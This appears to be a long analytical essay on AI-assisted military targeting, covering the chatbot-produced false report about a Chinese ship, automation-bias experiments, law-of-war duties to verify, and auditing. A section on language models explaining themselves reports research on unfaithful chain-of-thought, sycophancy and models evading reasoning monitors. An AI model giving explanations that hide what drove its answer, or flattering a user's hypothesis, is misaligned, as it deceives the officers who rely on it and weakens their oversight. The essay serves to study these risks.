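Andrew Moore, whom US Central Command hired in 2023 as its first adviser on AI, has described a related danger. In his example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. The person asks an AI system for evidence to support this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system may return 15,000 items that seem to support it, but the house may still be the wrong one.

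The example comes from an interview published on the night of the US elections in November 2026. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in criticism of American targeting, retells it in Persian. The case is hypothetical, and Moore didn't claim that anyone had bombed such a house. He used to run AI at Google Cloud, and Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* notes that he founded a startup, Lovelace AI. He may therefore also have a commercial interest in how armed forces buy these tools, though the argument doesn't depend on him.

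Young Journalists Club adds that many of the 15,000 items may come from one original source. If so, the second calculation applies, and the odds stay at 5 to 10 however long the list gets. The list could be nearly worthless even if every item were true and independent, because the man asked only for supporting evidence. A large database contains plenty of it about any house on a busy street, such as passing pickups, visitors with phones and a cousin in the police.

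How much a list of supporting items tells an officer depends on how often the same request would produce such a list for an ordinary house. Suppose the system would find 15,000 supporting items for 95 of every 100 military houses, but also for 90 of every 100 ordinary ones. The officer would probably feel certain after seeing the list, but it is only 1.06 times more likely to appear if the house is military (95 ÷ 90). It would raise odds of 1 to 10 that the house is military to only 1.06 to 10.

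This can happen without any fabricated data, because the system returns results for the query it was given. An officer could instead search for evidence against the idea, or run the same search on twenty neighbouring houses, which would take the software a few more seconds. According to Young Journalists Club, Moore advises examining the chain of evidence and weighing independent sources before the final decision.

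### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and had been produced partly with a chatbot.

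Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more detail from CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations headquarters asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards an interception, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered AI's role in it and called off the operation.

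The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. People can recognise a chatbot's answer when they see it in a chat window. But according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the finished report looked like any other, so commanders treated it as normal intelligence. They could not tell that nobody had properly checked the central claim, though it would have been easy to add a line saying "cargo identified by chatbot, not confirmed".

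It isn't clear whether the chatbot invented its conclusion or drew a bad inference from real documents. The Maritime Executive says it made the conclusion up, while Hindustan Times' summary could describe either mistake. A list of sources would quickly expose an invention, because it would contain nothing about nuclear parts. It would help less with a bad inference, because each document would be genuine and someone would have to notice that together they didn't support the conclusion.

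The whole story depends on CNN's anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government tool, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. The sources also said similar errors had happened before.

Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues in The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that the ship case is weak evidence about targeting software, because the analyst used a general chatbot for a job it wasn't made for. He is right that a specialised tool might have avoided the error, but the report still reached the people planning the operation, and they couldn't tell which tool had produced it. Tyler Saltsman, whose company sells small models that run without an internet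 connection, recommends such models in the same article. They would keep stray web pages out of the answer, but their calculations would be no easier to read.

### Reasons that somebody is keeping secret

Sometimes there is a good, plainly worded reason for a flag, but the operator isn't allowed to see it. Intelligence agencies hide the identity of an informant or the method behind an intercept from everyone who doesn't need to know it, including colleagues with high clearances. A label may therefore reach the targeting cell with only a vague description such as "sensitive source". This secrecy also makes double counting harder to catch, because two agencies that hide their informants from each other may not realise that they are paying the same person.

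A supplier may also treat a model's weights and training data as trade secrets and sell the armed force only the right to use the model. In that case, even the Pentagon's engineers can't check the training data for misleading cues, such as snow in the pictures of wolves. They can only test the software by giving it inputs and examining its outputs.

Outsiders can see even less than operators. Bateman and Manson (2026) write in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that the things largely hidden in the first month of the war with Iran included which military decisions the US was automating and how well the AI really performed. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether the military used software at all, as Airwars found when it asked about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

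There are decent arguments for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew the threshold and the training pictures could design better decoys, as the North Vietnamese did once they understood the sensors, and an informant whose name leaks may be killed. These are reasons not to publish such details, but they don't justify withholding a model's error rate from the officer who relies on it, or audit records from an investigator with a clearance who asks for them.

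### When a language model explains itself

A user can ask a language model why it flagged a target, but its explanation may match what happened inside the model or may only be the sort of thing people say when asked that question. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a statistician and former special operations intelligence officer, calls the process behind this a black box. The model has no log of its calculation to look up, so it writes its explanation in the same way as its original answer.

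*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its calculation. Researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one.

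In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent, so a reader of Claude's reasoning would usually not have learned what had changed its answer. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

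Something similar to the professor's remark happens in an intelligence cell when an officer types "we think this house is a headquarters, what does the evidence show?" and the model tends to say yes. Its explanation lists vehicles and phone calls but probably leaves out the officer's opinion. Manson says in GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* that the US military knows about this tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

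Other results are more reassuring. Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that says yes to both and argues well for each must be making up at least one of its reasons. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Nothing in these questions pushed the model towards an answer, so the contrast with the 25 per cent shows how much the result depends on the test. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that a model has trouble hiding its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps.

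The written reasons are therefore worth reading, especially for long problems. An odd step in them is a good reason to suspect the answer, but a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is sound. All these experiments used models that are now old, and there seems to be no comparable public test of the models the Pentagon uses for targeting.

### Should the model be readable, or only reliable?

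Rudin's answer to most of these problems is to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also says readable models need not be less accurate when the data consists of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can use more than 130 items of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted about as well.

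Each field in a phone record means something by itself, such as which tower the phone used or which number it called. An agency that scores people from these records should therefore at least try a model short enough for an operator to read before it uses a random forest. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether the NSA or Israel's Unit 8200 did this. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and a list of three rules will not find a tank hidden under branches.

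The opposing view is that an officer needs to know how often the program is right, but not why it flagged a target. London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They rely on trials instead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told The Western Journal that nobody can safely hand life-and-death decisions to systems "we cannot fully understand or verify". London would agree that we must be able to verify such systems, but not that we must fully understand them.

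In war, too, an accurate program could save lives even if nobody can explain how it works. Lynch recalls an argument by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who cited an analysis of civilian deaths caused by US forces in Afghanistan. Human misidentification accounted for about half of the deaths it examined. If such a program made half as many of these mistakes, refusing to use it would be hard to defend to the victims' families.

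In a hypothetical case, a readable program and an opaque one each flag 1,000 sites. The readable program's list includes 200 civilian sites, and the opaque program's list includes 100. If officers check neither list, the opaque program is better. If they can read the reasons and catch more than half of the 200 errors, fewer than 100 remain and the readable program is better, provided that they catch no errors on the opaque list. So readability is worth a loss of accuracy only if people use the reasons to reject bad targets. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for several years of work on this question. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help.

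London's argument is the better one where good tests exist. A drug trial works because later patients resemble those in the trial and somebody records who recovers. Targeting software is used on new terrain and against enemies who change their behaviour to defeat it, and the officers who described Lavender said that often nobody checked whom a strike on a junior suspect had killed. Without those results, the software's "tested reliability" is unproven, and an officer who gets neither test results nor reasons for a flag has to take it on trust.

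### What a better explanation could repair

Better methods could remove much of the opacity that comes from the model itself, but they are not close to doing so yet. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the work took specialists many hours. The same methods could in time show whether a language model's stated reason matches what happened inside it. Until then, an officer can ignore the explanation and check the documents the model cites, if it cites any and there are few enough to read.

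No such method can restore a date that somebody deleted. A perfect explanation of why the Minab school was on a target list might have been "because the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility", which would have been true but useless. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, made a similar distinction in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*. He expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations eventually, but thinks bad data will always be a problem. The remedy for lost provenance is to fix the databases so that every copy of a record carries its date, its origin and any objection to it.

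Orders and contracts impose secrecy, and a better explanation of a label may conflict with it. If the label is based on an informant's reports, the full reason includes his name, and the agency that recruited him is right to keep it from most of the people on shift. But the agency could still tell them the date of his last report and whether the second report on the screen also came from him.

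## Does the person who approves a target really check it?

An officer who can't find out why a program flagged a building can still check the building. She can ask for a new picture, look it up on a public map or find out who has been there lately. The American and Israeli armed forces both say that a person approves every strike, so it matters whether that person makes any of these checks.

### What a check must achieve in law

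The main rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

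Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians, and its examples include houses and schools. An officer who is unsure whether a school has become a barracks must therefore presume that it hasn't.

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It is still bound by customary law, the rules that states accept through their practice, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that customary law contains parallel rules on fighting. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* traces the general duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The US accepts the duties to distinguish and to take feasible precautions, but it long disagreed about how to treat cases of doubt. An earlier Pentagon manual, quoted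 by Just Security, stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" and objected that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The new wording is much closer to the treaty, though information that "indicates" something may still leave some doubt.

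Neither text gives a percentage for how much doubt protects a target. If any doubt did, hardly any attack would be lawful. Britain, a party to the treaty, declared that the rule on people applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. The ICRC accepts that states have resisted a strict reading and asks for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

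### Can a score be enough?

Just Security finds no particular reason in the law of war to treat the output of a program like SKYNET as inherently different from an informant's tip or an observer's report, since informants and observers also make mistakes. The important things are how much weight people give the output and what else they check. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, so a future program might do it as well as a person or better.

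One opposing argument is that a high score for belonging to a network does not show that a man fights. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends mainly on what they do, whereas metadata mostly shows whom they know and where they go. A treasurer's phone metadata may look much like a fighter's. Just Security also raises the concern that armed forces spend far more on finding targets than on recognising civilians, so their data is better suited to the first task. If people accept a program's choices uncritically, the legal problems are nearly the same as with an autonomous weapon, even though someone formally approves each strike.

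A well-tested score can reasonably count as evidence, but a score alone can't satisfy the duty to verify, because that duty depends on what else the attacker could have done. Suppose a program gives a 90 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, and a drone could watch his house for 20 minutes. An officer who has the drone and the time but fires without looking has not done everything feasible, even if the man turns out to be a fighter. If the man is about to fire a rocket, further checks may not be feasible. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, and under the earlier Pentagon manual, commanders could consider how much time, resources and money a precaution would take.

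Armed forces tend to answer these objections by pointing to the person in charge. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, AI tools have not changed the Israeli army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The same article lists automation bias among the technical challenges. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments can show how people behave when software advises them.

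### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for trusting it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could change the answer. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions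 described it as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Its opinion was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, those who knew a little more changed about 25 per cent, and those who knew most changed about 16 per cent. People apparently trust software more once they are somewhat familiar with it, then become more careful again when they know it well.

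A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so the cadets followed roughly 8 per cent of the wrong recommendations and the civilians 18 per cent.

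The cadets' military training may explain the difference, but so may their skill. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. But the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Another possible explanation is that the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or some 519 rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.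 The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because there were only two possible answers, so a cadet who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, although the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as good calibration, which it would be if the description were true. Officers in a war also rely on someone else's word that their software has passed its tests.

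### Soldiers who trust the software too little

Results from other armies give even less support to the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a program proposes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would harm many civilians.

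Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from the software. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He reports no automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

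One limitation is that officers can approve fewer strikes without checking them any better. If a program flags 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, an officer who distrusts it and rejects a fifth of the list at random would stop 20 of the wrong strikes and 180 of the right ones. An officer who reads the files might reject only 85 targets and still stop 40 wrong strikes. In an experiment that counts approvals, the first officer would look much more sceptical. The comparison with human analysts has a similar weakness, since an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much.

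Feelings about the enemy probably mattered too. A reader who went through the article's tables commented on Schneier's post that participants who felt more vengeful approved more strikes. If that is right, it gives some support to the Israeli officer who trusted a statistical method more than a grieving soldier, though a person still had to approve what the method produced.

In an Australian experiment, software labels made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainees controlled a crosshair and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct labels on the objects, some had wrong ones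 and some had none. Each trainee watched 12 films, giving fewer than 1,000 decisions in total, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, limits the result to fairly simple situations in which people are confident of what they see.

### When there is nothing to look at

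People behave very differently when they can't see the answer for themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each picture as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

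When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before they heard the robot to 54 per cent after it disagreed. People who changed their answer had been less confident, averaging 49 out of 100 against 66 for those who kept it. The task was not a model of how armed forces identify targets, and the robot had been built to seem human, which may have made it more persuasive.

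The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger had a gun, so they didn't need a label, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on. An officer with clear drone video of a truck is closer to the trainees, but one who reads a name from Lavender is closer to Holbrook's participants, because a picture can't show whether someone belongs to Hamas. The Israeli experiments don't fit this pattern neatly, since their participants also relied on what others told them and yet became more cautious with software. They may have hesitated because many civilian deaths were expected, whatever they thought about the target.

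Most of these experiments may also underestimate automation bias in real work. In the aircraft and robot tests, people answered before they heard the advice, and many people dislike abandoning an answer they have given, whereas Maven's yellow box is on the screen from the start. The advice in these tests was also wrong about half the time. A useful program is wrong much less often, so an officer who has confirmed 300 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

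Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds for each Lavender target were probably wrong, and that the army used the program at confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The officers said their superiors had approved the 20-second check. In both accounts commanders decided how far to trust Lavender's list, so an officer who accepted it may have been following orders, without any psychological bias.

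### One minute in Kuwait

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly probably wasn't working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

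The British inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet's path changed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace that could have shown the classification was wrong.

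Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by the Army's habit of relying on the automatic settings. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so even a very low false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real missiles.

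The crews have a strong argument. A real anti-radiation missile could have killed them, and a person who needs five minutes to check would be too slow to stop it. But most of the targets that Maven and Lavender process pose no immediate threat to the officer who approves them. A commander who chooses when to bomb a building can usually check it first.

People have also killed by ignoring a computer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors reported it descending as if to attack. The crew would probably have held fire if they had trusted the data. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. That slightly overstates what Aegis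 did, because it did not simply display the word "airliner".

### Eight hours in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota through the city by drone. They believed the driver worked for the local branch of Islamic State and was loading explosives. After about eight hours they fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of a house, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded probably held water.

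The public accounts do not mention a program that recommended the car as a target. People watched the video and combined it with other intelligence. They had received a warning about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and then treated each stop and container as further evidence. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the strike, though he said the child was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' assumptions.

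A fair test of targeting software would therefore compare the mistakes people make with and without it, on similar targets and in a similar amount of time, rather than compare the software with a perfect human observer. No armed force has published such a comparison. In Kabul, a program might have stopped the strike if it had put a box around the child, but it would have made the crew more certain of the same mistake if it had labelled the containers "possible explosives".

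### How long does each target get?

Even eight hours were not enough in Kabul, and some checks are too short for anyone to learn much. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 26 eight-hour days. In 20 seconds, he could not compare two intelligence reports to find out whether they came from the same informant.

For the war with Iran there is no comparable figure, so the next calculation is only an illustration. It combines the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours with the 20 people who, according to an account of army exercises that Kahn and colleagues cite, could do the work of a much larger targeting cell. If all 20 did nothing but check targets for 24 hours, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. More realistic assumptions reduce this quickly:

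| People checking | Hours each person works | Checks per target | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 2, by different people | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 4 minutes |

Nobody has published how many people worked on the Iranian targets. Staff had also prepared many of the files long before the war, so the time spent on those targets on the day was only part of the total. In Minab, the early preparation contributed to the problem because the file was years out of date.

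Half an hour is enough for some checks. A person could find a school's website in five minutes, but might need days to establish whether the man who carries a certain phone is a fighter. Targets also don't arrive evenly through the day, so at busy times there is less than the average time to check each one.

Shereshevsky gives another illustrative comparison. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. With 250 working days a year, a team could spend two and a half days on each of the 100 targets. If it received 50 targets in an eight-hour day, it would have less than ten minutes for each.

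### What a useful check needs

Extra time helps only if the officer has new evidence to look at. If a program proposes a house because of phone records, rereading them slowly won't reveal that the suspect gave his phone to his brother. A recent video or a source who knows the family might. For the invented launcher under the trees, the officer would want data from a second sensor or a lower-flying drone, and the date of every picture. It would also help if she wrote down what she saw in the unmarked image before seeing the label.

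The person who approves a target also needs to be alert. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which people searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which would be dangerous in someone approving strikes on a night shift.

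An officer who finds a problem must be able to stop the strike. That is hard if the aircraft is already waiting and her commander wants more targets. The software can make it harder, because an officer who wrongly rejects its advice has to answer for that alone. If she accepts the advice and the target turns out to be a lorry, she can put part of the blame on the program. Dobos and colleagues call this moral buffering and explain that it can lead people to protect themselves at the expense of good judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite research that points the other way, since people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the commander has treated officers who refused before.

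Staff should record each refusal and the reason for it. Without a record, the next shift may approve a target that an earlier one rejected, and the developers won't learn that the program keeps labelling cranes as launchers. The number of refusals is also useful but ambiguous, because an officer who approves 500 targets in a row may have had an excellent list or may have stopped checking. A supervisor could test which by adding a few files known to be false, much as airport security managers insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

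Even a careful check of every proposed target misses what the software leaves out. War on the Rocks distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system favours it, from workflows that remove options before the commander knows they exist. The West Point experiment could not test for this second problem, because participants always made their own identification first. To find such omissions, someone has to search a sample of the discarded material, such as frames in which the program drew no box.

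### Who gets the time that software saves?

Software can make better checks possible because analysts spend so much of their day collecting material. Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes gathering records about a building and ten minutes judging them, and a program cuts the gathering to five minutes. Her commander can then give her 55 minutes to judge each building, which might be long enough to find the playground, or keep the judging at ten minutes and have her assess four buildings an hour instead of one.

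Automation could therefore free people to think, but in wartime the pressure is mostly to target more buildings. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, 2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces work through their prepared list and start demanding new targets. The figures that officials and Palantir like to publicise also count targets and strikes, and don't include the time anyone spent on a file. Since Minab, Maven has reportedly gained a feature that searches for evidence that would disqualify a target, which uses some of the system's speed for checking.

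Shereshevsky sees a danger even if every target on the longer list is lawful. The law permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't require them. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone, sometimes from moral restraint and often because they hadn't found them or couldn't attack them all. Software removes part of that practical limit. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For strikes that rely on such software, the law could presume an attack illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or could allow civilian harm only for high-value targets.

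He admits that "high value" would be hard to define and that a fixed limit could encourage the other side to keep its fighters among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would strike as many targets as their staff could find by hand.

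## Can these systems be audited, and do any rules require it?

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often Maven or Lavender is wrong, or how long officers usually spend on a target. An audit could measure both. In an audit, someone other than the user examines whether a system works as claimed and why it gave a particular output. Auditors can test the software before a war, read its records during one, and find out after a strike what was really there. Very few rules require armed forces to allow this when the software only recommends targets.

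### Testing before use

A useful test of recognition software needs pictures that resemble the place where the army expects to fight. For the valley with the suspected launcher, testers would collect pictures of similar forests in different seasons, taken by the same satellites and drones, with plenty of timber lorries, mobile cranes and inflatable decoys in them. People who didn't build the software would label the pictures. Somebody would set the threshold before the test, because a developer who could choose it afterwards would pick the one that gave the best result.

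The testers should also report results separately for each set of conditions, because a combined score would hide poor results in snow behind good ones in sand. Three kinds of terrain, two sensors, and day and night make 12 combinations. With 300 lookalikes in each, the test needs 3,600 labelled pictures. An army may not have that many from a country it has never fought in, but it can drive its own lorries through a similar forest and film them.

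A platform that merges databases needs a different test. Testers could add 50 invented buildings, with records more than ten years old, to a copy of Maven and ask ordinary targeting staff to draw up a strike list. The testers would then count how many of the 50 reached the list without anyone asking for a newer image. Such a test before the war with Iran might have revealed that some staff expected Maven to catch old data.

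Programs like Lavender are the hardest to test, because a photograph can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. Testers can only check such programs against people whose role they know from other evidence, such as prisoners, and those people may not resemble the ones the army has yet to find.

An army can also run new software beside its existing process for a few months and record its suggestions without showing them to anyone who picks targets. This gives realistic results at no risk to civilians. But the results apply only to the version tested, and developers may retrain the software often.

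### Does a recommendation count as a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review before a state adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s.

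A missile that picks its own target with a classifier clearly needs a legal review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that proposes a target but leaves the attack to someone else needs one too. A narrow reading of the requirement exempts such software because it harms nobody by itself and is closer to a map or a radio than to a bomb. Otherwise, the argument goes, armies would have to review every spreadsheet and weather forecast that informs an attack.

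The broad reading relies on the word "method", which covers the way an army uses its weapons. Bombing people because their score is above a threshold is arguably a method of warfare, whoever gives the final order. The broad reading is more convincing when the software's output usually settles who is attacked, and the narrow one when the software only helps an analyst find documents. Whether a program needs a review therefore depends on how officers actually use it. Lavender would need one if the six Israeli officers' account is right, but probably not if it is only the database that the army describes.

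A review is also a limited check, because the state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Few parties to the treaty are known to do this routinely. The lawyers also need error rates from a realistic test to tell whether the software distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough to be lawful. They approve the system as it is on that day, but its settings can change later. When Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold, the program marked many more people, though its code may not have changed. Reviewers could address this by approving a version only for a stated place, purpose and range of thresholds.

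### A log of one decision

During a war, auditors depend on logs. For the vehicle under the trees, an invented log entry might look like this:

| What the log records | Entry | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vehicle recogniser 4.2 | Whether a fault found later affected this flag |
| Inputs and their dates | Drone frame from today, site report from nine years ago | Whether the evidence was old |
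| Score and threshold | 0.61, with the threshold at 0.60 since yesterday | Whether the flag exists only because someone lowered the threshold |
| Reviewer | Officer 117 | Whether mistakes cluster on one shift |
| Time the file was open | 18 seconds | Whether a real check was possible |
| Decision and reason | Approved, no reason given | What the officer relied on, if anything |

Software can fill in everything except the reason, so keeping the log takes the officer very little time. The recorded time, 18 seconds here, may not match how long she spent on the decision. She may have discussed the vehicle in a meeting for half an hour before opening the file, or left another file open while she fetched coffee. A single short time is therefore weak evidence, though 500 in a row would be hard to explain.

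The log should also include targets that officers rejected and detections that nobody opened. Otherwise auditors can estimate how many approved targets were wrong, but not how many launchers the software or the officers missed.

Someone who expects blame may want to change a log entry. The software can make this harder by adding to each entry a number calculated from the previous entry. If anyone alters an old entry, the later numbers will no longer match, and comparing the log with a copy kept by another office will reveal the change. This can't stop someone from entering a false reason in the first place.

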